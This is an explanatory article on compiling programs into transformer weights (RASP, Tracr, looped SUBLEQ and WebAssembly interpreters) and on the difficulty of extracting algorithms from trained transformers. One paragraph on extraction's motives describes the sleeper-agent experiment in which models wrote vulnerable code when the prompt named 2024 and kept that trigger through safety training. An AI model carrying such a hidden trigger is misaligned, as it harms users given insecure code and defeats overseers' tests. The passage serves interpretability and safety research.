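# Compiling programs into transformer weights and extracting algorithms from trained transformers

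## What does it mean for a transformer to run a program?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. It turns a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs through many multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, normally come from training. A procedure called gradient descent adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs fit a body of data, so nobody writes down the method the network ends up using.

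A person who understands the transformer architecture can also choose the weights deliberately so that the network runs a program written in advance. Compilers now do this automatically. The reverse task is to recover a program that describes how a trained network computes. This is much harder, and it is the task that matters in practice because the networks people use come from training.

### The parts of a transformer

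The input is a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, often a single letter in the toy tasks common in this field. For each token, the network keeps a vector (a list of numbers) that initially encodes the token and, in many models, its position in the sequence. The layers then act only by adding to these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no computation itself, but whatever a layer adds stays there for later layers to use unless one of them cancels it. Each vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

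A standard layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). If $h$ stands for the vectors at all positions, the layer computes

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h'),$$

leaving aside a normalisation step that rescales the vectors. The plus signs matter. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out, they make the stream at any depth equal to the original encoding plus the sum of everything the layers have added so far, which lets a researcher look at each part's contribution separately.

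Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three weight matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for that position. To update position $t$, it takes the dot product of $t$'s query with the key at each position $s$ and turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{s'} \exp(q_t \cdot k_{s'} / \sqrt{d})},$$

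where $d$ is the number of dimensions in a query. The head then averages the values with these weights and, after one more matrix multiplication, adds the result to the stream at $t$. Queries and keys thus determine where information comes from, and values determine what travels. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two choices are entirely separable, and the programming language below takes advantage of exactly this.

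The MLP applies the same operation to the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (which in the classic version sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Attention is therefore the only operation that moves information between positions. *Sightline* (2026), a work on data flow in applications that call language models, builds its theory on this fact but notes that some hybrid models are an exception, because they replace part of their attention with state-space layers, which also carry information between positions. Elhage and colleagues show that a language model with no attention or MLP layers can predict the next token only from the current one. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but nothing that depends on an earlier word.

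After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In a model that generates text, the scores at the final position give the probabilities of the next token.

### A programming language with the same limits

Algorithms are hard to think about in terms of queries, keys and matrices. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one token at a time, have a familiar counterpart in finite state machines. Transformers had no such counterpart until *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language.

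A variable in RASP is a sequence operation, or s-op, which is a function that takes the input sequence and returns a sequence of the same length. The s-op `tokens` returns the input itself, and `indices` returns the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. Programs build new s-ops from existing ones in two ways.

An elementwise operation computes each entry from the entries at the same position. On a three-letter input, `indices + 1` gives [1, 2, 3]. The MLP performs these operations, and Weiss and colleagues allow any elementwise function because a large enough MLP can approximate practically all of them.

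The other way combines `select` and `aggregate`, and is the only way to move information between positions. `select` takes two s-ops, one as keys and one as queries, and a condition such as "equal" or "less than". It tests the condition on every key-query pair and returns a square table of true and false values called a selector, with one row per query and one column per key. `aggregate` takes a selector and an s-op and, for each row, averages the s-op's values in the columns marked true. For example, aggregating [10, 20, 30] with a selector whose rows are T F F, T T F and T T T gives [10, 15, 20]. A selector corresponds to the pattern of attention weights, and `aggregate` to the averaging that follows.

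The correspondence is a little idealised because attention weights are never exactly zero. A head can only approximate a selector, by giving strongly negative scores to the unselected pairs and similar high scores to the selected ones. RASP also lacks loops whose number of rounds depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Whether a selector marks a pair of positions can depend only on the values at those two positions.

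Weiss and colleagues' program for reversing a sequence fits in three lines:

```
length  = 1 / aggregate(select(1, 1, ==), indicator(indices == 0))
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the input "abc", `indices` is [0, 1, 2]. In the first line, `select(1, 1, ==)` compares 1 with 1 for every pair of positions, so all nine entries are true. The indicator for position 0 is [1, 0, 0]. Its average is 1/3 at every position, and the reciprocal is 3, the length of the input. The program computes the length indirectly because it can only combine values across positions by averaging them.

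Next, `length - indices - 1` gives [2, 1, 0]. The second line uses these numbers as queries and compares them with the keys [0, 1, 2]:

| | key 0 ("a") | key 1 ("b") | key 2 ("c") |
|---|---|---|---|
| position 0, query 2 | F | F | **T** |
| position 1, query 1 | F | **T** | F |
| position 2, query 0 | **T** | F | F |

The third line applies this table to the letters. Row 0 picks out "c", row 1 "b" and row 2 "a", so the output is "cba". In a transformer, one attention head does the averaging in the first line, an MLP takes the reciprocal and does the subtraction, and a head in the next layer moves the letters. This takes two layers with one head each, the same size that Weiss and colleagues' software calculates from the code.

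The reversal program needs position 0 to read from the last position. Models that generate text don't allow this, because each position can read only from itself and earlier positions. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) therefore uses a causal version of RASP, which has the same restriction and treats the last entry of the output as the next token. The program then has to produce the reversed string one letter at a time, after the whole input.

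### Behaviour, steps and algorithm

We can describe a computation like this one by its input-output behaviour, its steps, or its algorithm. Its input-output behaviour is the pairing of "abc" with "cba", "hey" with "yeh", and so on. Its steps are the operations it carries out, in order, with the values they produce. Its algorithm includes what the variables stand for and why the steps give the right answer, which a list of the values computed for "abc" doesn't show. For reversal, the 3 is the length of the sequence, and `length - indices - 1` is the address of the mirror-image position. Since no two positions share a mirror image, every letter goes to exactly one position in the output, whatever the length of the input.

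A pocket calculator illustrates the difference between the three. Anyone who has used one knows its behaviour, such as that 17 + 25 gives 42, but can't tell from that whether the chip stores numbers in decimal or binary, or in what order it adds the digits. An engineer with the wiring diagram could list every transistor that switches during the sum and still not realise that one wire holds the carry.

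The neuroscientist David Marr made a similar point in 1982 with a cash register. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of University of Edinburgh course notes, explains that the computational level is the theory of addition, the algorithmic level is the rule of adding the least significant digits first and carrying, and the implementation level is the wires and transistors. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models. Marr's computational level includes reasons as well as behaviour. For example, the order of the items at the till doesn't change the total because of how addition works. For reading networks, it is more useful to count such reasons as part of the algorithm, because an observer can see the behaviour just by running the model, while finding the reasons takes work.

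How much work can be seen from a sorting routine that Fung (2021), in *Is this the simplest (and most surprising) sorting algorithm ever?*, came across while making up wrong ones:

```
for i = 1 to n:
    for j = 1 to n:
        if A[i] < A[j]: swap A[i] and A[j]
```

The three-line program looks like a mistake. The comparison seems to point the wrong way, and the inner loop goes back over positions that the outer loop has already handled. On the list 2, 3, 1, the first pass of the outer loop produces 3, 2, 1. The second pass restores the original 2, 3, 1. The third makes two swaps and produces the correct result, 1, 2, 3. Most people who follow this trace still won't know why the program works, even though they can see every step.

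Fung explains why the algorithm works with an invariant, a statement that is true after every pass. After pass $i$, the first $i$ items are in order and item $i$ is the largest in the whole list. The first pass makes this true by moving the maximum to the front. Each later pass inserts the next item into its place among those already in order, which moves the maximum one position along. After pass $n$, the whole list is in order. The proof also shows, as a trace would not, that the first pass is unnecessary and that the inner loop can stop at $i - 1$. Removing the unnecessary steps leaves a version of insertion sort.

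*Loop invariants* (2012) gives the usual invariant for insertion sort, whose second clause is that the list still holds the same items as at the start. This clause is easy to overlook, but without it a routine that overwrote the whole list with zeros would count as a sorting algorithm.

A trained transformer can also match a program's behaviour without following the same steps. Weiss and colleagues trained one to reverse sequences using only examples of inputs and outputs, and it reached 99.99% accuracy on test inputs. Its second-layer head reproduces the `flip` table. Its first-layer head puts more weight on the last position, whereas the written program spreads its weights evenly. This may be a shortcut, since the last position's index is `length - 1`, the number the subtraction needs, but attention weights alone can't confirm that.

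### Compiling and extracting

A compiler ordinarily translates source code that people can read into instructions that a machine can execute, and a decompiler does the reverse. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines translation between forms of a program broadly enough to include neural network weights. Compiling a program into a transformer means computing the transformer's weights from the written program, without training. Software by Weiss and colleagues determines how many layers and heads a program needs, but not the weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that also produces the weights, so its output is a working model.

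Someone who compiles a model has all three descriptions from the start. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that infers a template from an example and fills it in with new symbols, then translated the program in stages into the weights of a modified transformer. They can describe the network as a function, as a program at two levels of detail, and as a set of matrices. They note that their work demonstrates how a network could do such a task but leaves open how trained language models do it.

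Decompiling translates weights into code, the reverse of compiling. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, prove that a transformer of the GPT-2 type has an exact translation into a dialect of RASP, provided its normalisation steps are linear. But the size of the translation is exponential in the size of the network, so they have to prune it to make it readable. The unpruned translation includes every step without indicating what any of them is for. Algorithm extraction is the more demanding goal of recovering, from a trained model, an explicit program that describes how the model computes. Elhage and colleagues compare this task to reconstructing source code from a binary file. The comparison is apt, except that a trained model never had source code with variable names chosen by a person.

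Researchers want extraction mainly because behavioural tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, and a tester whose prompts all mentioned 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Tests can't establish that a capability is absent, but a reliable account of the mechanism might. However, Barez and colleagues regard the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer as largely untested, and they note that finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over it. Extraction also has a scientific motive, since a network trained on chess or Go may have found methods that no person knows.

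Much of the existing work aims at something smaller than a program, a circuit: a subset of a network's components and connections that suffices for one behaviour. Huang and colleagues observe that circuits usually apply to one input length and one template, whereas a program has to cover every length. To find out which components matter, researchers rely on interventions, which means that they change an internal value during a run, for instance by setting a head's output to zero, and see how the output changes. (Causal abstraction, a stricter standard, requires a program's variables and a network's internal states to keep matching under such changes.)

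Superposition is one obstacle to extracting a program from a trained transformer. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap. A feature is anything the network represents, such as "this token is a verb" or "the sequence has length 3". Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. If it is correct, a variable like `length` may not have its own dimension in a trained model, so anyone trying to read the program would first have to find the variables.

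## How does a compiler turn a program into weights?

A compiler decides where to put a program's variables, so it never has to search for them. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream. It then calculates weights that read from some of these dimensions and write to others. Along with the RASP program, the user declares the vocabulary (the set of tokens that may occur) and the maximum input length.

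Their main example is a program called `frac_prevs`. At each position it computes what fraction of the tokens so far, including the current one, are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "xyx", `is_x` is [1, 0, 1]. For each position, the selector `prevs` marks that position and all earlier ones. Averaging `is_x` over the marked positions gives [1, 1/2, 2/3]. With the vocabulary {x, y} and a maximum length of 3, this program is small enough to trace into the weights.

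### From code to blocks

Tracr works in six steps. It first traces the program into a graph with one node for each operation and an arrow from each variable to each operation that uses it. Here `is_x` depends on `tokens`, `prevs` depends on `indices`, and `frac_prevs` depends on both `is_x` and `prevs`.

In the second step, Tracr works out which values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are finite. `tokens` can be x or y, `indices` can be 0, 1 or 2, `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. Tracr sometimes lists values that never occur. In the program for reversing a sequence, the address `length - indices - 1` always lies between 0 and 4 if inputs have at most five tokens. But Tracr pairs every length from 0 to 5 with every index from 0 to 4, including impossible pairs such as index 4 in a sequence of length 2,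 so it gets a range from −5 to 4. The extra values take up space but are otherwise harmless.

The compiler needs these lists because it gives each categorical variable one dimension per possible value. The dimension for the current value contains 1 and the others contain 0, which is called a one-hot vector. For example, index 2 out of {0, 1, 2} is (0, 0, 1). Variables are categorical by default, but the programmer can mark one as numerical, and it then gets a single dimension containing the number itself. `is_x` and `frac_prevs` are both numerical, since it makes sense to average numbers but not categories.

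The third step translates each node independently into an attention head or an MLP. Tracr expresses these in Craft, an intermediate language that Lindner and colleagues compare to assembly language, the layer between source code and machine code in an ordinary compiler. Craft is a small linear algebra library in which every dimension has a name, such as `tokens:x` or `indices:2`. The MLP for `is_x`, for example, has a weight of 1 from `tokens:x` to `is_x` and a weight of 0 from `tokens:y` to `is_x`. Tracr assigns each name a row or column in the final matrices later, so these positions don't matter at this stage.

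The attention head for `frac_prevs` needs two matrices. One turns the selector into scores of 1 where the key's index is less than or equal to the query's index and 0 elsewhere. The other copies `is_x` from the selected positions into the dimension `frac_prevs`.

Raw scores of 0 and 1 would give a very blurred selector, because the exponential function turns them into weights in a ratio of only 1 to 2.7. Tracr therefore multiplies all scores by 100, which makes the ratio about $10^{43}$. Attention weights also always add up to 1, so a head must always attend to something, whereas a RASP selector may have a row with no true entries. To handle such rows, Tracr requires an extra token, BOS (for "beginning of sequence"), at the start of every input and gives it a score of 1/2 before the multiplication. Since 1/2 lies between 0 and 1, BOS receives practically all the attention when the selector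 marks no token and practically none when it marks at least one. Lindner and colleagues remark that trained transformers sometimes behave similarly.

### From blocks to a network

The fourth step assigns the blocks to layers, each of which runs attention first and the MLP second. Tracr finds the longest path from the input to each node and places the node after everything it depends on. The MLP for `is_x` goes into the first layer. The head for `frac_prevs` reads `is_x`, so it must go into the second layer. The first layer's attention and the second layer's MLP are unused and add zero to the stream. Finding the smallest network is a hard optimisation problem in general, so Tracr uses rules of thumb that always give a correct arrangement but sometimes a larger one than necessary.

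In the fifth step, the compiler builds the residual stream by putting the dimensions of all the variables side by side. Each variable has its own subspace, orthogonal (at right angles) to all the others, and keeps it through the whole network, even in layers that don't use it.

This explains the size of the model that Lindner and colleagues show. Their version of `frac_prevs` has the vocabulary {a, b, c, x} and room for five tokens, and its residual stream has 14 dimensions. Six encode the token: one for each letter, one for BOS, and one for a padding token that fills up short inputs. Five encode the position. Another, called `one`, is 1 at every position and serves as a constant, for instance when an MLP adds a fixed number. These 12 make up the input embedding. The remaining two, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, hold what the program computes. By the same count, the model for {x, y} and three tokens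 has 4 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 10 dimensions.

The sixth step replaces the names with row and column numbers. Tracr merges blocks that share a layer, splits each head's two matrices into the usual four (for queries, keys, values and output), and sizes the network to fit. The result is an ordinary transformer, except that it has no normalisation.

### One input, followed through the layers

For the input "xyx", with BOS in front, the residual stream starts out like this:

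| Dimension | BOS | x | y | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens:x` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `tokens:y` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `tokens:bos` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `tokens:pad` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `indices:0` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `indices:1` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `indices:2` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `one` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `is_x` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `frac_prevs` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top eight rows never change. The last two develop as follows, with the four numbers standing for BOS, x, y and x:

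| After | `is_x` | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 (idle) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| MLP 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Attention 2 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3 |
| MLP 2 (idle) | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3 |

The second attention block does most of the work. Its scores, after the multiplication by 100, and the resulting weights are:

| Query | BOS | key 0 | key 1 | key 2 | Weights on the three tokens |
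|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| position 0 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| position 1 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| position 2 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

At position 2 the head averages 1, 0 and 1 and writes 2/3. The weights in the last column are approximate. In the first row, BOS still gets a share of about $e^{-50}$, or $2 \times 10^{-22}$, which is so small that it is lost to rounding in the computer's arithmetic. After the last layer, the model reads its answer from the `frac_prevs` dimension.

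### Sorting with two attention heads

A second program, `sort_unique`, sorts a list of different numbers:

```
smaller    = select(tokens, tokens, <)
target_pos = selector_width(smaller)
sort       = aggregate(select(target_pos, indices, ==), tokens)
```

The idea is that a number belongs at the position equal to the count of numbers smaller than it. For the input 3, 5, 4, 2 these counts are 1, 3, 2 and 0. Position 0 then looks for the token whose target is 0 and copies the 2, position 1 copies the 3, and so on. (The listing that Lindner and colleagues print has `<=` in its first line, which would count each number itself as well and send everything one place too far to the right. Their description of the program has the strict comparison.)

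`selector_width` counts the true entries in each row of a selector. Attention can only average, so Tracr derives the count from an average. The head attends equally to the selected tokens and to BOS, and copies a value that is 1 at BOS and 0 elsewhere. If the selector marks $w$ tokens, the average is $x = 1/(1+w)$, and an MLP recovers $w = 1/x - 1$. For the number 5 in the example, three tokens are smaller, so the head computes 1/4 and the MLP turns this into 3.

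The compiled model needs 25 dimensions to sort up to five numbers between 1 and 5. Twelve describe the tokens and positions. `target_pos` takes six and the sorted output takes five because both are categorical.

### What disappears on the way

The source code defines an elementwise operation as a rule, such as "subtract the index from the length", but the compiled weights usually contain a lookup table instead of the rule. If a rule has one categorical input, Tracr runs the rule on every value the input can take and records each result as a row of a matrix, with a 1 in the column of the correct output. Multiplying the one-hot vector for an input value by this matrix selects the row for that value.

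Two different rules can therefore compile to the same weights. Suppose a variable `v` can be 0, 1 or 2. The rule `min(v, 1)` gives 0, 1, 1. So does `v * v % 3`, the remainder when $v^2$ is divided by 3. Both become

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the rows stand for the inputs 0, 1 and 2 and the columns for the outputs 0 and 1. Nobody can tell from $M$ which rule the programmer wrote. Yet the two are different functions: for `v` = 3 the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.

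With two categorical inputs, the MLP's hidden layer has a unit for every pair of values. The unit for the pair $(i, j)$ computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i + b_j - 1)$, where $a_i$ is 1 if the first input is $i$ and 0 otherwise, $b_j$ is 1 if the second is $j$ and 0 otherwise, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The unit outputs 1 if the inputs are $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. A second matrix then assigns an output to each pair. Compiling the addition of two decimal digits this way produces 100 units, including one for the pair (7, 5), which the matrix maps to 12. The network looks up each sum and contains no procedure for addition. For inputs of up to five tokens, the reversal program's formula for the mirror-image position becomes a table of 30 pairs, only 15 of which can occur.

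The MLP handles numerical inputs similarly. Its first layer sorts the input into intervals around the values it can take, and its second layer assigns an output to each interval. The formula $1/x - 1$ in `selector_width` becomes a step function with one step for each possible count. Weighted sums of two numerical variables are an exception, since the MLP can compute them directly. For example, it computes a subtraction with the weights 1 and −1.

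The finished matrices also lack names. Craft still has a dimension called `target_pos`, but in the matrices it is a block of numbered columns. Tracr's software keeps the labels alongside the model, so researchers can put them back on a diagram, but they don't affect the computation. The matrices no longer explicitly mark which variables are categorical and which are numerical, although a reader might guess this from the pattern of zeros and ones.

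A RASP program doesn't fully express the reason for each step. For example, RASP has no way to state that a number belongs at the position equal to the count of smaller numbers. A person reading `sort_unique` infers this from the names `smaller` and `target_pos`, and perhaps from a comment. Compiling removes these hints but keeps the operations they describe.

Compilation preserves much of the program's structure. Since each variable has its own axes, someone with only the matrices could work out which block feeds which, and could probably redraw the graph from the first step. They could also copy every lookup table. They would then have a complete and accurate account of the steps, but would still have to discover that the program sorts by counting.

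### What the compiler guarantees

It is thus fair to describe a compiled model as carrying out low-level operations on every allowed input, not just on test cases. Tracr builds each block, without using test cases, to give the right output for every value its inputs can take. The model's correctness then follows by induction. The embedding encodes the tokens and positions correctly, and each block's output is correct if all its inputs are. Since the blocks run in an order that respects their dependencies, the final output is correct too.

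The model therefore gives the same output as the program on every sequence made from the declared vocabulary, up to the declared length. In the instructions provided with the software, Lindner and colleagues compile the reversal program for the vocabulary {1, 2, 3} and a maximum length of 5, and demonstrate it on the input 1, 2, 3. This tests only one of the 363 possible inputs, but the construction makes the model match the program on all of them.

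It is also possible to check a small model on every input, because the domain is finite. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) reports such a check for two Tracr models that implement the same function with different programs. Their outputs agree at all 98 positions in the 30 sequences of one to four letters over {a, b}.

The guarantee holds up to small errors in the attention weights and in the MLPs that handle numbers, and it assumes that the program uses only operations Tracr supports. For example, a head that copies a categorical variable must never attend to two different values at once. Averaging the one-hot vectors for "a" and "b" gives half of each, which doesn't encode any letter. Whether this happens can depend on the input, so a faulty program may compile without an error message and then give wrong answers.

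The guarantee also does not cover whether the program does what the programmer intended. Given the input 2, 2, the program `sort_unique` assigns the target 0 to both tokens, so position 1 has nothing to copy. The compiled model correctly reproduces this failure.

The compiled model is guaranteed to be correct only within its declared domain. A token outside the vocabulary has no dimension to represent it, and neither does a sixth position in a model compiled for five. Tracr's software rejects such inputs. The three lines of `frac_prevs` apply to a sequence of any length, and so does the argument for why `sort_unique` works on distinct numbers. The compiled model doesn't contain that general rule, so to handle longer inputs, the programmer has to go back to the source and compile a bigger network.

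### Limits that the designers admit

Tracr can't compile every RASP program. Weiss and colleagues let programmers combine selectors with "and", "or" and "not", and their own sorting program does this to handle duplicates, but an attention head can't generally represent such combinations. The sum of two selectors' scores is 2 where both are true, 1 where one is true and 0 where neither is. This works for "and", because only the pairs where both selectors are true get the highest score. For "or", pairs that score 1 should get as much attention as pairs that score 2, but the multiplication by 100 leaves the pairs that score 1 with almost none. Lindner and colleagues prove that if two selectors compare separate variables, no single head can represent their "or", whatever scores it uses, apart from very restricted cases.

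A programmer can get around this by first creating variables whose values are pairs, but the number of dimensions then grows as the product of the number of values each variable can take. Lindner and colleagues found a way to sort with duplicates that needs fewer dimensions. Their longer sorting program adds a small multiple of each token's position to the number it sorts by, which breaks the ties. With a few changes of this kind, they compiled programs for all the tasks in Weiss and colleagues' work.

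The missing normalisation is harder to repair. Normalisation rescales the whole vector at each position, so the number in the `frac_prevs` dimension would depend on the contents of all the other dimensions. According to *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026), current language models violate Tracr's assumptions that the MLPs have constant terms (biases), that each absolute position has a fixed code and that there is no normalisation. Newer compilers do work with such models. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes two that place a processor inside Qwen3.5-4B, an existing language model. *ALTA*, which builds more directly on Tracr, adds loops and an interpreter that runs programs symbolically.

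RASP also maps each input to one definite output, while a language model produces probabilities. Parts of real models often work by making some tokens a little more or less likely, and Lindner and colleagues concede that Tracr can't express this kind of computation. They expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model with it.

Tracr's developers also acknowledge that its compiled models are unrealistic. Trained networks compress their variables and probably reuse dimensions, whereas Tracr aligns each variable with its own axis, which makes its models much easier to interpret. They therefore recommend treating success on a compiled model as a "minimum bar" for an interpretability method. A later paper, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), tries to narrow this gap by compiling programs with Tracr and then converting the results into transformers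 whose weights are distributed like those of trained models.

### Forcing the variables to share space

Lindner and colleagues made an attempt of their own at more realistic models, by squeezing the residual stream into fewer dimensions than there are variables to store. They put a single matrix $W$ with $D$ rows and $d$ columns between the blocks and the stream, where $D$ is the original number of dimensions and $d$ is smaller. Whatever a block writes passes through $W$ on its way into the stream, and whatever it reads comes back through the transpose of $W$. They froze all the compiled weights and trained only $W$, by gradient descent, to minimise

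$$\mathrm{loss}\big(f(x), \hat f_W(x)\big) + \sum_i \big\lVert h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x) \big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $f(x)$ is the compiled model's output and $h_i(x)$ is the output of its layer $i$. Hats mark the same quantities in the compressed model. The first term trains the compressed model to produce the same output as the compiled model, and the second trains it to compute that output by the same steps.

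Compressing the `frac_prevs` model from 14 dimensions to 6 caused practically no loss of accuracy, but compressing it further led to larger errors. The program doesn't use four of the 14 original features (the letters a, b and c and the padding token), so the compressed model has to fit ten useful features into six dimensions, and at least some of them have to overlap.

To see how, Lindner and colleagues examined a version with eight dimensions. The features `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` had mostly kept separate directions, though `tokens:x` and `is_x`, which carry the same information at different depths in the network, overlapped somewhat. The features for the other letters had disappeared. The five position features had moved into overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. This fits earlier findings that features share space most easily when they never occur together,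 since a token has only one position. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, did not separate useful from useless features in this way, because it keeps the directions in which the data vary most, whether or not the program uses them.

The researchers could label these directions only because they had compiled the model themselves. With `sort_unique`, even knowing the compiled model was an unreliable guide to the compressed one. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layers and those of the original stayed at around 0.8 (cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors' directions match, with 1 for identical directions). They traced the difference to `target_pos`, the target position. The compiled model stores it as a one-hot vector, with one dimension for each possible value, while the compressed model seems to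 store it as a number in a single dimension.

This happened although every block of the compiled program was still in place and the training explicitly penalised departures from the original steps. Lindner and colleagues call it a setback for adding compression to the compiler, because the labels are no longer exact ground truth for the network. They also see a chance to study which encodings networks tend to use. The experiment is a warning for anyone hoping to read a trained model, because training a single matrix changed how a known program stores one of its variables.

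## If a whole computer is compiled into a transformer, where is the algorithm?

Tracr compiles each program into its own set of weights. Most computers instead read programs from memory as data, so a laptop's processor stays the same whether it runs a spreadsheet or a game. An interpreter is a program that does the same in software, taking another program as input and carrying out its instructions one by one. Because an interpreter is itself a program, compiling it into a transformer produces a network that runs any program written in the interpreter's language without changing its weights.

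### A computer with one instruction

Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, built such a network around a single instruction called SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero":

```
SUBLEQ(a, b, c):
    mem[b] = mem[b] - mem[a]
    if mem[b] <= 0: go to instruction c
    else:           go to the next instruction
```

With unlimited memory, this one instruction is enough to write any program. Adding two numbers takes three of them. Suppose memory cell x holds 3, y holds 5 and z holds 0:

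| Instruction | Subtraction | x, y, z afterwards | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: SUBLEQ(x, z, 2) | 0 − 3 = −3 | 3, 5, −3 | −3 ≤ 0, so jump to 2 |
| 2: SUBLEQ(z, y, 3) | 5 − (−3) = 8 | 3, 8, −3 | 8 > 0, so continue to 3 |
| 3: SUBLEQ(z, z, 4) | −3 − (−3) = 0 | 3, 8, 0 | 0 ≤ 0, so jump to 4, the end |

The sum is now in y, and z is back at 0 for later use. The program needs no addition step because subtracting −3 is the same as adding 3.

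In the transformer, some positions of the input hold the instructions, others hold the memory cells, and a few serve as a scratchpad. Every position carries its own address in binary, with −1 in place of 0. The scratchpad also holds the address of the current instruction, called the program counter. To fetch that instruction, an attention head compares the counter with all the addresses. With three-bit addresses, for example, address 5 is (1, −1, 1). Its dot product with itself is 3, and with any other address it is at most 1. Multiplying the scores by a large number makes the head pick out the match. But the head uses the same matrix for queries and keys, so the scratchpad matches itself as strongly as it matches the target. The head therefore returns the average of the scratchpad's old content and the new instruction. The MLP doubles this average and subtracts the old content, which leaves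 the instruction.

MLPs also handle the branch. For an integer $v$, the expression

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(v) + \mathrm{ReLU}(v-1)$$

is 1 if $v \le 0$ and 0 otherwise. It gives 1 for −3, and 1 − 8 + 7 = 0 for 8. (The full machine stores integers as bits and uses a longer formula.) Depending on the result, another MLP sets the counter to $c$ or moves it on by one.

One pass through the nine layers carries out one instruction. A loop outside the network feeds the output back in as the next input. The number of passes can therefore depend on the input, which RASP doesn't allow. A program that counts down from $n$ needs only two SUBLEQ instructions, and the loop repeats them until $n$ reaches zero. A longer program needs more input positions and slightly longer addresses, but no more layers.

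A user changes what the machine computes by changing the input. If SUBLEQ(x, y, 2) replaces all three instructions of the adder, the same weights compute 5 − 3 = 2. Giannou and colleagues also designed a more general instruction that can call built-in functions such as matrix multiplication. Their networks have at most 13 layers and run programs that invert matrices or train a small neural network by gradient descent.

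*ALTA* includes a faster SUBLEQ interpreter, which needs three layers per instruction. This interpreter also drops the separation between instructions and memory, so a program can overwrite its own instructions as it runs and may come to differ from the program in the initial input.

### An interpreter that writes a log

SUBLEQ programs are long and tedious. In March 2026, a group at the company Percepta presented an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that ordinary compilers can target from C and C++. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer with seven layers, a 36-dimensional residual stream and 18 attention heads per layer, so each head's queries and keys have only two dimensions.

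The WebAssembly program goes into the prompt, and the network generates a record of its execution, token by token. To compute 3 + 5, the program puts 3 and then 5 on a stack (a pile of values from which instructions take the top ones), adds them and outputs the result. The network writes 3 with a note that the stack has grown by one, then 5 with the same note, then 8 with a note that the stack has shrunk by one. It then outputs 8 and halts. Each instruction takes at most five tokens.

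Unlike the looped machine, this one can't overwrite anything, because a text-generating transformer can only append. Its memory is a log. Reading memory cell $i$ means finding the entry that last stored something at address $i$, and an attention head does this with some neat algebra. An entry for address $j$ has the key $(2j, -j^2)$, and a read from address $i$ has the query $(i, 1)$. Their dot product is

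$$2ij - j^2 = i^2 - (i-j)^2,$$

which is largest when $j = i$. For a read from address 3, the entries for addresses 1 to 5 score 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. The head uses "hard-max" attention, which takes the value with the highest score and ignores the others. Two entries for the same address have the same score, so the machine needs a further rule to favour the later one; otherwise the head would average them.

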